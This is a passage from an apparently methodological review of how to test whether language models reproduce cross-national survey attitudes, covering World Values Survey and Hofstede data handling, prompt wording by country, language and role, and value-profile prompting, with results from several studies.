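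The files contain other weights that are easy to pick by mistake. In the World Values Survey file for Germany, the "equilibration weight" is 0.654 for all 1,528 respondents, which makes the German sample count as 1,000 people. In the file for China, the population weight is about 458,827 for each of 3,036 respondents, which adds up to China's population of 1.39 billion. Weights that are the same for everyone in a country cancel out of the formula, so applying only these weights gives the unweighted mean. They matter when pooling countries, for example to calculate a world average.

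Missing answers cause trouble more often. The World Values Survey questionnaire codes "don't know" as −1 and a refusal as −2. Suppose 95 people give answers that average 5 and five people say they don't know. If the researcher forgets to remove the codes, the mean is 4.7. Interviewers also have instructions not to read these options aloud, so a prompt that includes "don't know" as a choice gives the model an option that the human respondents did not hear.

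Removing the codes is enough when few people fail to answer. In the European Social Survey data behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the median respondent answered all 47 questions on values. But 14.9% did not place themselves on the left-right scale, and 13.2% did not say whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People who avoid such questions may well think differently from those who answer, and if so, the mean represents only those who answered. At least one language model refused to answer these two questions at all, so the main analysis excludes both questions.

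Survey dates also need checking, because some national surveys took place after their wave officially ended. The seventh WVS wave includes a few from 2023, and the sixth, officially 2010 to 2014, includes surveys from as late as 2016. Anyone testing how well a model reproduces attitudes in a particular year should use the date of each national survey, not the wave's official dates.

### Questions to leave out

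Some questions have no answers in some countries. The survey did not ask Egyptians or Iranians about prostitution or casual sex, and it did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality or sex before marriage. The Chinese data lack answers on security and political regimes, among other topics, which is partly why Haslett and colleagues kept to 19 items. Researchers can drop the question, as Jian and colleagues did, or the country, as Tao and colleagues did with five. *LLMs and Cultural Values* keeps both and compares the countries that have answers to each question. This skews the selection of countries, because surveys tend to omit a question where it is most offensive. Without Egypt and Iran, the human means for casual sex probably lie closer together than they would if both countries were included.

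Other questions make little sense when the respondent is a program. The VSM asks about health and nervousness, and the WVS asks how important leisure is. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4, with no perspective in the prompt, sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. Averaging those two answers gives a score that doesn't describe any respondent. Asking the model to answer as a person mostly solves this. Zhong and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, instead assigned such questions a neutral 3 out of 5 so that they could still calculate Hofstede's dimensions. That works poorly in a test of cultural differences because it gives every country the same answer, which compresses the differences between countries.

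A question is also useless if people everywhere answer it alike. Nearly everyone calls family very important, so a model that gives the same answer for every country will score well on it. *LLMs and Cultural Values* excludes 16 of its 39 WVS questions from the correlation analysis because the answers vary too little between countries. These include the items on family and friends, two on the benefits of science and all eleven on qualities children should learn.

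Dividing the standard deviation of the country means by their average is one way to measure how much countries differ, but it needs care with yes/no questions because the result depends on how the answers are coded. If 20% of people say yes in one country and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.6 when "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1. It falls to 0.2 when they are coded as 1 and 2, though the countries differ just as much. Dividing the range of the country means by the length of the scale avoids this problem.

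*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on only one WVS question, chosen because the answers span nearly the whole scale. It leaves out alternatives that models were more likely to refuse. That is a reasonable choice for a single experiment, but if many studies did the same, they would miss the most divisive subjects, where countries differ most.

Finally, the prompt should not already contain the answer to a test question. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses 21 WVS questions, tells the model whether the simulated person trusts others and therefore leaves that question out of the test. The personas also include a score on an index of values, which overlaps with the test less obviously, because two of the test questions, on homosexuality and on whether men make better political leaders, are components of the index. The study flags both. A good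 result on these two questions partly reflects information already in the prompt.

### When the same question means different things

Using the official translations in a multilingual test gives the model the wording that the human respondents heard, but that wording doesn't always mean the same thing across languages. The English WVS question is whether "having casual sex" can be justified. According to the back-translations in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the German version specifies frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. Only the Arabic wording covers an unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years. VSM translations come with even less assurance, because the *VSM 2013* page on Geert Hofstede's website publishes researchers' submissions "without quality control".

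This is one case of a wider problem that survey researchers call measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every country. A simple model of an answer makes the idea precise:

answer = a + b × attitude + error

Here b measures how strongly answers rise with the attitude, and a is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers usually check invariance in steps. They first test whether the same questions belong together in every country, then whether b is equal (metric invariance), and then whether a is equal (scalar invariance). A difference between country means reflects a difference in attitude alone only if scalar invariance holds. If two populations have identical attitudes but harsher wording lowers a by one point in one country, the survey will show a one-point gap that has nothing to do with culture. Habits of answering, such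 as avoiding the ends of a scale, can also create a gap between populations with identical attitudes.

A model that reproduces a gap between countries' survey answers has reproduced a survey result. We can call that gap a cultural difference in attitudes only if the questions measure the same attitude in the same way among the human respondents in each country (measurement invariance). Differences in wording can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model accurately represents what Germans think about casual sex and receives the question in English. It should give the answer Germans would give to the English wording, but the test would mark it wrong if they answered the German wording differently.

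The standard checks need several questions on the same attitude, so they can't be run on a single question, such as one about divorce. Niszczota and colleagues couldn't run them with two items per trait, and recommend longer inventories for future tests. But longer inventories can still fail the checks. They note that the HEXACO-100, a 100-item personality inventory, lacks scalar invariance across cultures.

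### Using Hofstede's scores

The unreported constants in Hofstede's published scores limit what anyone can do with them. Write a country's human score on some dimension as h + k, where k is the unknown constant, and the model's score as m + c, where c is whatever constant the researcher picks. The error for one country is then

(m + c) − (h + k) = (m − h) + (c − k)

and the second part depends on the researcher's choice. For two countries A and B, the constants cancel:

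(m_A − m_B) − (h_A − h_B)

Researchers can therefore safely compare gaps between countries, but they cannot measure level shifts. The VSM's instructions recommend adding a constant to bring the scores between 0 and 100, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that the models' scores spread too widely for any constant to work. This is partly because the formulas multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so an error of half a point on one five-point question can move a dimension by 20 points.

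The published file exists in two versions. The 2015 version trims scores that fell outside the 0-to-100 range, such as Greece's 112 for uncertainty avoidance, according to the *Dimension data matrix* page on Hofstede's website. The page lists Nepal and Sri Lanka separately because too few reference countries were available to anchor their scores.

A more serious difficulty is that scores from the current VSM may not match the published ones. Many of the published scores for individualism and power distance go back to Hofstede's original study of IBM employees, who answered an older set of questions. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three scales of the current VSM to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Their country scores correlated only weakly with the published ones (0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence).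 The questions within a scale did not vary together across countries either. Cronbach's alpha was 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance, where researchers usually want at least 0.70. Results were similarly poor among young female students alone, a group chosen to limit differences other than country.

Real people who answer the current questions do not reliably produce Hofstede's published scores, although students do not represent whole populations and national cultures may have changed since his first survey. A language model that imitated those people perfectly would also fail to match the published scores. This weakens every test that feeds a model's answers to the 24 questions into the formulas and compares the result with Hofstede's table, including the tests by Cao and colleagues and by Luther and Brown. The WVS is the better benchmark for testing attitudes because researchers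 can compare a model's answer to a question with people's answers to the same question.

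## Wording the prompt: country, language and role

After choosing the questions and the human data, a researcher has to tell the model which country to answer for. There are four common ways to do this. The examples below are for Mexico and use the wording from *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 comparison by James Wedgwood and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University.

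| Prompt | Words added for Mexico |
|---|---|
| Language | None, but the question is in Spanish |
| User | "I am from Mexico." |
| Role | "Answer as if you are from Mexico." |
| Prediction | "How do you think someone from Mexico would answer?" |

The wording of the prompt may matter when a question is about attitudes, though it shouldn't for a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old American is old enough to drive. The user prompt describes the person asking but never requests a Mexican answer, so a model that ignores the description has made no mistake. The role and prediction prompts often produce different answers, even though both require the model to work out what a Mexican would say.

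Tao and colleagues used a role prompt, Durmus and colleagues used a prediction prompt, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used a user prompt. When such studies disagree, the disagreement may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from the models.

### The four prompts compared

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 13 pairs of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. All four prompts were in the pair's language, so the last three prompts combine the country with its language.

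Their main score is directional alignment, which measures how much closer a prompt brings the model to the human answers:

directional alignment = distance from default answer to human answers − distance from prompted answer to human answers

The default answer here is the one the model gives in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1. If the options have an order, the distance is the average gap between each person's answer and the model's, as a fraction of the length of the scale. If they have no order, it is the share of people who chose a different option from the model. The score is positive if the prompt moved the model towards the population and negative if it moved the model away.

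| Model | Language | User | Role | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 from the human answers. Asking in the local language changed its answers by an average of 0.137 on the same scale, but left them no closer to the human ones. The prediction prompt reduced the distance to 0.27. It did better than the role prompt in all 13 pairs for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 of the 13 for Qwen.

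Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, scoring almost the same with all three country prompts. The prediction prompt beat the role prompt in only 7 of the 13 pairs, about what chance would give. The study has one answer for each combination of question, pair, prompt and model (21,008 in all), so a gap of 0.001 between two prompts is not meaningful.

Every prompt, including the prediction prompt, ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. This wording may have lowered the prediction scores, since "your view" could be confusing after a request to predict a Mexican's answer.

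Refusals complicate the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to 96.7% of the prediction prompts and Gemini to 79.0%, so Gemini's slightly higher score of 0.075 covers fewer questions. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, and the Arabic-speaking countries are among those where the prompts helped most. It refused the role prompts less often, answering 86.1% of them.

### Where naming the country helped

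The largest improvements were on religion. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.187 on questions about religion and science and 0.111 on questions about work and economic fairness. Qwen also scored 0.187 on religion and science, and 0.090 on gender and social inclusion. Among individual questions, results improved a great deal on the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. They improved little or got worse on trust in institutions, the fairness of elections and what is essential to democracy. Qwen's scores for the categories covering trust and democracy were slightly negative.

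Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do better on differences that outsiders can easily see. Plenty of text in any language mentions that Egyptians are more religious than Britons, but much less compares how much Indians and Chinese people trust their civil service. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated how much India's trust in institutions exceeds the world average and missed that China's is also well above average. A model could produce this pattern by relying on countries' reputations as easily as by knowing their people's attitudes.

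The prompts also helped most with countries whose answers were far from the models' default answers. Jordan had the highest prediction score for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen's answers moved away from those of all three countries. When a model's default answers are already close to a country's, a prompt has less room to improve the match and is more likely to worsen it.

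The comparison didn't include prompts that named the wrong country, so some of the improvement might come from naming any country at all, if doing so moves the answers away from a secular default. That can't fully explain the results on religion, because GPT-5.4 placed the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. The evidence that the right name mattered is weaker on other subjects.

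### Why the distance can't reach zero

The models in this study gave one answer to each question, while people in each country gave different answers. If 60% of a population says yes and 40% says no, a model's best answer is yes, which is still 0.4 from the human answers. The distance can be zero only if everyone in the population agrees. GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.27 is therefore partly error and partly ordinary disagreement among people.

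The unavoidable part of the distance is the same before and after prompting, so it cancels out when we subtract one distance from the other. We can therefore still use directional alignment to compare prompts fairly, as long as the model answers the same questions each time. The prediction prompt removed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's total distance (0.073 out of 0.34), which is a larger share of the part that a single answer could have removed.

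On an ordered scale, the single answer with the smallest distance from the population is the median, which can be quite different from the mean. Pakistan wasn't in the study, but its answers on divorce are an example. The mean is about 2.3, and nearly two-thirds of respondents chose 1. A model that answers 2 is closer to that mean, but its distance from the population is about 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for a model that answers 1. A researcher interested in country means could therefore pick the wrong prompt by relying on this score.

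Asking the model what share of people would choose each option avoids both problems, because a set of percentages can match the human distribution exactly.

### Separating the country's name from its language

Wedgwood and colleagues always wrote their country prompts in the local language, so their results can't show whether the same wording would work as well in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn, tests this directly. It came out as a preprint in November 2025 and was published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Its ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are older than the ones Wedgwood and colleagues tested.

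The study covers 11 countries, each paired with one language, and uses four prompts:

- the local language, with nothing added
- the local language, with "reply from the perspective of a human"
- the local language, with the perspective of, say, a Turkish person
- English, with the perspective of a Turkish person

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked 63 questions, 24 from the VSM and 39 from the WVS, and ran each combination 12 times with varying settings, which produced 332,640 answers. They used official translations where these existed and had first-language speakers check the rest. They also translated each recurring phrase only once, so that accidental differences in wording between questions couldn't affect the answers.

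For each question or VSM dimension, they then correlated the models' country means with the human ones across the 11 countries. A correlation of 1 means the simulated countries differ in the same pattern as the real ones, whatever the size of the differences. The last column of the table comes from a different calculation, which takes one country at a time and correlates its answers to 23 WVS questions with the model's answers for that country.

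| Prompt | Across countries, VSM | Across countries, WVS | Across questions, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Changing only the prompt's language reproduces the differences between countries poorly. This approach came last for all ten models on both surveys. Its average correlation was about zero on three of Hofstede's dimensions (indulgence, power distance and masculinity).

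The advantage of English over the local language when the prompt names the country is less certain. It also appears in all ten models, but it is only 0.06 on the WVS questions. It is much larger on the VSM, but there each prompt's average is based on only six dimensions, and the human scores have the problems that Gerlach and Eriksson found. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn don't test whether any of these differences are statistically significant.

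They suggest that models may hold their knowledge of how cultures compare mainly in English. A simpler possible explanation is that changing the language along with the country distorts the comparison. A quirk in how the model handles Turkish, or a harsher word in the Turkish translation, will look like a difference between Turkey and the other countries. This problem doesn't arise when every prompt is in English, because only the country's name changes.

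Prompting in the local language does help with some questions. Japanese respondents rate the justifiability of casual sex at 2.67 out of 10, while the models' average for Japan across all prompts is 4.61. The models came closest to the human rating when the prompt was in Japanese and named Japan.

### When the wrong country fits better

The last column of the table, where the two country prompts seem about equal, is a poor measure of how much the models have learned about each country. The models' answers resemble those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan under almost any prompt, so correlations for these countries can be high even if the models have learned nothing about them. With Dutch prompts that mentioned only "a human", for example, the correlation with the Netherlands was already 0.84.

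When the English prompt asked for an Indian perspective, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.20 with Indian answers and 0.72 with American answers. Prompts for other countries serve here as a wrong-label control. The prompt for an Arab perspective matched Indian answers better than the Indian prompt did, with a correlation of 0.57.

With English prompts, the right name gave a better match than any other name for only four of the 11 countries: Egypt, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The right name still helped, beating the average of the wrong ones by 0.16. But for India, asking for Arab answers gave a better match than asking for Indian ones.

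Naming a country can also make an error worse. Only 25% of Japanese respondents named hard work as an especially important quality for children to learn, the lowest share in the 11 countries. The models' figure was 51% when prompts were in Japanese and named no country. When prompts named Japan, the figure was 72% in Japanese and 73% in English. The models evidently drew on Japan's reputation for hard work. Some written replies were cruder still, with Llama 3.1 several times beginning with "Comrade" when asked to answer as a Russian.

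### What happens without a role

GPT-4's contradictory answers about leisure came from prompts with no role, which leave a model free to answer as a person or as an AI. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the Claude models and Gemini were especially likely to answer as an AI. They excluded all answers to prompts without a role from their main analysis, so the "language alone" results above come from prompts that asked for a human perspective.

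Models also generally give more valid replies when the prompt assigns a role. The share of valid replies was 89.7% with no role, 92.7% for "a human", 95.0% for a named country in the local language and 96.6% for a named country in English. GPT-4 changed most, rising from 55% with no role to 96% with a named country in English, while GPT-3.5 fell from 86% to 70%. In Farsi with no role, GPT-4 gave a valid answer only 36% of the time.

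Differences in how often the model gives a valid reply can distort a comparison of prompts. The questions with the fewest valid replies were on national pride and abortion, and attitudes to abortion vary widely between countries. A prompt that gets the model to answer such questions is therefore tested on harder questions than one that lets it refuse them. The safest comparison uses only questions that the model answered under every prompt.

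### Evidence in favour of the local language

At least one study found a larger effect of the prompt's language. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5, to state what percentage of people would choose each option on 144 WVS questions. They tested ten countries in English and the local language, using three methods: naming no country, assigning a role, and assigning a role with five examples of the country's real answers. Switching from English to the local language improved alignment with human opinion in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and method.

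The score is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. For China, the average over the eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the prompt was in Chinese, and to 0.836 when it was in English with a Chinese role. Using both the Chinese prompt and the role gave 0.859. On these figures, the language raised the score about as much as the role did, and the gain from using both was nearly the sum of the separate gains.

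The models differ in ways the average doesn't show. Given a Chinese role, GPT-4 scored much higher when the prompt was in Chinese rather than English (0.872 against 0.825). GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, scored almost the same in both languages (0.898 and 0.895). With a German role, it scored 0.913 in both English and German.

Liu and colleagues' score also differs from Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's main correlations because it measures whether the answers for China get closer to real Chinese answers, not whether China ends up in the right position relative to Germany. If switching from English to any other language made a model's answers more varied or less liberal, the scores for many countries would improve even though the language had given the model no information about any of them. Asking for China's answers in German would be a good way to check for this.

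*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by Kimmo Eriksson and two colleagues, tests how well four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predict how people in a named society would rate everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. For 16 societies, the team repeated 30 of the scenarios in the local language. This raised the correlation between the predicted and real differences between societies by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. The result contradicts Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's finding that English works better, though Eriksson's team used newer models and asked about norms.

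The same study compared Algerians and Saudis, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation can't explain the differences between their answers. None of the four models reproduced those differences, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Prompting in Arabic may bring a model's answers closer to those of Arabic speakers in general, but the language can't supply information about how one Arab country differs from another.

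### Why fluency isn't enough

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that is better at a language such as Danish also reproduces Danes' attitudes more accurately. It used three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The language of the prompt (Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese) was the only clue to the country.

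Rystrøm and colleagues described a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and had the model summarise the ten interviews, rather than asking it the survey questions directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imaginary citizen as for or against, which gave the share in favour of, say, abortion. They correlated these shares with the real ones across topics.

Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Their language skills had no significant relationship with the match in Danish and Portuguese, and the more skilled models matched less well in Dutch. These trends are fragile because each family had only three models, but they rule out a simple rule that models with a better command of a language match its speakers' values more closely.

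This may be partly because the language tests don't cover attitudes. GPT-4o scored 93% on a test of Danish idioms, and the other Danish tests covered grammar, names and general questions. A model can pass all of them and still be wrong about how many Danes approve of abortion. The later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model answers, also rely mostly on English, so they may give it much the same opinions in every language. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill matters up to a point, because a weak model can't follow the instructions, and that other things matter more after that. The Gemma models, which started from a lower level, fit this idea.

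Inconsistency was a bigger obstacle to matching human values than poor language skills. Rewording a topic changed the models' shares in favour much more than resampling the survey respondents changed the human figures. Models with more stable answers matched human values better, and the match was more strongly related to stability than to language skill. The best match was still only about 0.4.

When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish, three models were closer to American values, and in Portuguese none were. For most pairs of countries, the correlation between human answers is between 0.7 and 0.95, so fairly small changes can decide which country a model is closest to.

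Models built for a particular language don't solve the problem either, at least at the sizes tested so far. Wedgwood and colleagues tried Jais-2-8B, a small Arabic model, on their three Arabic-speaking countries. With the prediction prompts, its answers moved slightly away from the human ones (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 scored 0.114. A small Russian model, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, did a little better than GPT-5.4 with the role prompt (0.020 against 0.012) but much worse with the prediction prompt (0.010 against 0.081). Both models are probably far smaller than the models they were compared with, so these results are weak evidence of what a large Arabic or Russian model could do.

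### Variations within a role

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) lists nine wordings that researchers commonly use for role prompts. Each combines one of three ways of giving the role ("You are a...", "Think of a..." or an imaginary interview) with one of three ways of describing the person (a plain phrase, a labelled attribute or a name such as "Ms. Garcia"). A name is the riskiest description for studies that compare countries, because there are Garcias in Mexico, Spain and the United States.

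Phrases for nationality can be ambiguous, since "a Chinese person" could live anywhere and "someone from China" could have left long ago. Haslett and colleagues sensibly followed the wording of the human data. The WVS identified its respondents as nationals, so the prompt for those questions included "You are a Chinese national". The moral questionnaire identified people by where they were from, so its prompt included "You are from China".

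However, a more specific prompt doesn't guarantee better answers. Most respondents in Eriksson and colleagues' survey were students, so the team asked GPT-5 to predict the answers of students in particular. This changed its estimates considerably. For the average scenario, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at only 0.73 across societies. But their correlation with the real students' answers was barely higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

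Changes in wording have unpredictable effects, so a result from a single wording is weak evidence about a model. For example, when Eren and colleagues searched automatically for better instructions, Llama 4's error fell by more than half. A careful test uses several wordings of the same kind and reports how much the results vary. The effects of answer order and scale format need separate checks.

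### Choosing a prompt for the purpose

The prediction prompt is the best starting point for estimating how a country's population would answer. It was the most accurate wording for three of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models and no worse than the other wordings for the fourth. The prompt should ask for the percentage choosing each option and leave out any mention of the model's own view. It is still unclear whether English or the local language works better, so it's worth trying both on questions with known answers. For ranking countries, English is more practical because only the country's name changes between prompts.

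A role prompt makes more sense when the researcher wants individual respondents, each with an age, a job and opinions. Repeatedly asking for the average Mexican's answer won't simulate a sample of different Mexicans. A role prompt is also the right choice for studying role-play itself, including the stereotypes that come with it.

An audit of what ordinary users receive should use the language and user prompts, even though the answers to them match the human data worst, because most people who write to a chatbot in Turkish don't ask it to answer as a Turk. For the same reason, the audit shouldn't add "reply from the perspective of a human", and it should count the answers that a model gives as an AI. Low directional alignment isn't a failure in this kind of audit, because the prompts don't ask the model to match any group of people.

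To find out whether the language or the country's name changes the answers, a study has to vary them separately, as Niszczota and colleagues did with Americans and South Koreans. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* can't do this for Nigeria because it uses English as the local language there. It can test the effect of naming Nigeria, but not the effect of a Nigerian language. Adding Hausa or Yoruba would make that test possible, but each would represent only some Nigerians, while the survey average covers them all.

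## Giving the model a value profile instead of a country name

Naming Japan in the prompt made models overstate how much Japanese people want children to learn hard work, an error that fits the country's reputation better than its survey answers. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about both their own values and the values they thought their community held. In nearly all of these cultures, models playing community members matched the perceived community values more closely than people's own values.

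A value profile is meant to get around such crude pictures by stating the values in the prompt.

### A profile of the average or profiles of people

A researcher can write one profile from a country's average answers, or many profiles that each describe one respondent. The average profile takes less work, since it needs one prompt per question and can be written from published country scores. But it may match almost nobody in the country.

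In an invented country, half the people rate the importance of God at 10 out of 10 and rate divorce at 2, while the other half rate God at 1 and divorce at 8. The country's mean rating for divorce is 5. Its average profile describes a lukewarm believer who rates God at 5.5. If real people of lukewarm faith rate divorce at 7, a model that correctly predicted this person's rating would answer 7, which is two points too high for the country.

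In general, if f(v) is the model's answer for someone with values v, then

average of f(v) over all respondents = f(average v)

is only guaranteed when f is a straight line. Individual profiles avoid the problem. They also keep the information about which values go together, such as how many devout people sign petitions, and they produce a range of answers for each country.

### Building a population from real respondents

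Abels and colleagues build each profile from one WVS respondent's answers to the ten map questions, with one sentence per answer. A language model writes a sentence in advance for every possible answer, so two people who gave the same answer get the same sentence. When the tested model answers a new question with a respondent's profile, Abels and colleagues record the probability it assigns to each option, instead of only the number it picks, and average these probabilities over all the sampled respondents.

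If N is the number of respondents, the simulated share of the population choosing option r is

P(r) = [p₁(r) + p₂(r) + ... + p_N(r)] / N

where p₁(r) is the probability of r with the first respondent's profile. If one profile leads the model to put 60% on "very important" and another leads it to put 20%, the simulated share from those two people is 40%. The simulated country mean follows from these shares.

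The twelve models tested come from five families and range from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash down to a version of Qwen 3.5 small enough to run on a laptop. The 35 test questions cover topics including religion, work, health, military rule, cheating on taxes, and confidence in the police and parliament. Nine of the ten countries lie on the outer edge of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The tenth, the United Kingdom, represents the Western countries that models usually simulate well.

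The error on each question is the gap between the simulated and human country means, divided by the length of the scale:

error = |simulated mean − human mean| / (highest option − lowest option)

An answer that is 0.9 points off on a scale from 1 to 10 therefore has an error of 0.1. Abels and colleagues compared the value profiles with three other prompts. One asked for the answer of a typical human, one asked for the answer of a typical person from the country, and one described a respondent by demographic traits such as age, gender and education.

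### Smaller errors, especially for Ghana

They first checked how far a country's name alone would move a model on the map. Asked to answer as a typical human, Gemma 4 31B landed among the Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved it towards that country's real position, but consistently not far enough. This compression contrasts with Luther and Brown's test, where GPT-5 seemed to overshoot on Hofstede's questions, so a researcher can't correct for the effect of a country's name by assuming it is always too weak.

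On the 35 test questions, value profiles gave the smallest errors for most combinations of model and country. The generic and country prompts did fairly well on the United Kingdom and much worse on countries less prominent in the training text. Value profiles helped those countries most, with Ghana among the largest gains, so the errors became more even across countries. This matters for reproducing cultural differences because a simulation that is right about the United Kingdom and badly wrong about Ghana misestimates the difference between them by the full size of its error for Ghana.

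The improvement over country prompts also appeared on most questions, so a handful of easy ones can't explain it. Larger models did better with value and demographic profiles, but size made no clear difference with generic or country prompts. This may mean that larger models are better at inferring one attitude from another without having a more accurate picture of each country.

The choice of countries probably makes the average gain larger than it would be worldwide. If country prompts leave a model too close to the middle of the map, the countries at the edges have the most room for improvement. But Japan and Taiwan were among the countries that newer models placed least accurately in Daryani and colleagues' test, so this was a hard set.

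The method could be expensive because each profile needs a separate query for every question. But as Abels and colleagues added respondents, the error fell quickly over the first few and then levelled off.

A study of individual Americans suggests why so few may be enough. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of each person's values from some of their answers, then used that description to predict their other answers. On a set of American opinion polls, sorting people into eight types and using one description for each type predicted answers about as well as giving each person their own. But they chose the eight types to fit the data, and eight respondents picked at random could easily miss one of the types.

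### What the sentences add

The sentences contain only information from a respondent's original ten answers. But when Abels and colleagues put those answers into the prompt as plain questions and answers, the errors were substantially larger. The gain from value profiles therefore comes partly from how the information is presented.

Sorensen and colleagues found the reverse. Raw answers predicted people's other answers best, and the written descriptions kept a little over 70% of the useful information. The results probably differ because Sorensen and colleagues had trained their predicting model to use each kind of input. A summary can't contain more information than the answers it summarises, but it may be easier to use for a model without that training.

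The two studies also differ on whether value profiles beat demographic ones. In Abels and colleagues' test, they did. In Sorensen and colleagues' data, value profiles won on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, but not on the American opinion polls, which are the closest to the WVS. The demographic descriptions for those polls included political affiliation, which is nearly an attitude itself.

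Abels and colleagues' prompts name the country as well as giving the profile, so the model's associations with the country could still explain part of the result. When they left nationality out, the results changed a lot for prompts containing raw answers or demographic traits, but only modestly for prompts containing value sentences. A stronger test would be to label profiles with the wrong country. If Ghanaian profiles labelled "Sweden" still produced Ghanaian answers, the values would clearly matter more than the name.

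A value profile can also trigger stereotypes. Errors were larger when the sentences only stated a position than when they also warned against reading too much into it, for example by noting that opposition to homosexuality needn't imply conservative views on everything else. Without the warning, the tested model evidently relied on a stereotype to infer the person's other views, much as it does with countries. Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences made no significant difference.

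To measure how much each item in the profile helped, Abels and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which average the change in error from adding an item to different combinations of the others. All ten items reduced the error on average. But the item on national goals, which separates people who put free speech and participation first from those who put order and stable prices first, reduced the error a great deal for Japan and Sweden and increased it for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

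It might therefore be better to choose the relevant values for each question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried this with 152 profiles of real Americans, each covering 19 values. They gave a model personal dilemmas and asked for advice suited to each person. The advice reflected the person's priorities better when the prompt, instead of listing all 19 values, named only the two relevant values the person cared about most and any relevant ones they cared little about. However, the study tested advice, not the accuracy of simulated survey answers. In a survey simulation, the researcher would also have to choose the values before seeing how people answered the test question, or the choice would leak the answer.

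Abels and colleagues caution that accurate country means don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. Yao and colleagues' data suggest that predictions for individuals could be weak outside a questionnaire. Their participants filled in a questionnaire that measures ten basic values, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and later ranked the values that guided their judgement in concrete situations. The questionnaire scores correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People's priorities also changed with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction much more weight than conformity on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

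A language model translated the situational values into Schwartz's ten categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the 53%. Country means can also be accurate when individual predictions are poor, if the errors cancel out. But a profile that predicts another survey answer may not help much in predicting what someone would do in a particular family quarrel.

### Putting national scores in the prompt

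Several studies use the simpler approach of giving the model a country's published culture scores. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. Its human benchmark came from laboratory experiments that used software to infer people's emotions from their faces as they dealt with pointless official procedures. Each region had 120 to 150 participants.

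They simulated 200 people for each region. They treated the region's Hofstede scores as averages, assumed some spread around them and drew each person's scores at random. The prompts also described the person's demographics, family background, profession, personality and past attitudes to policy. They were written in the language of the human experiment. For comparison, the same models were given the scenario in English with no description of a person or culture.

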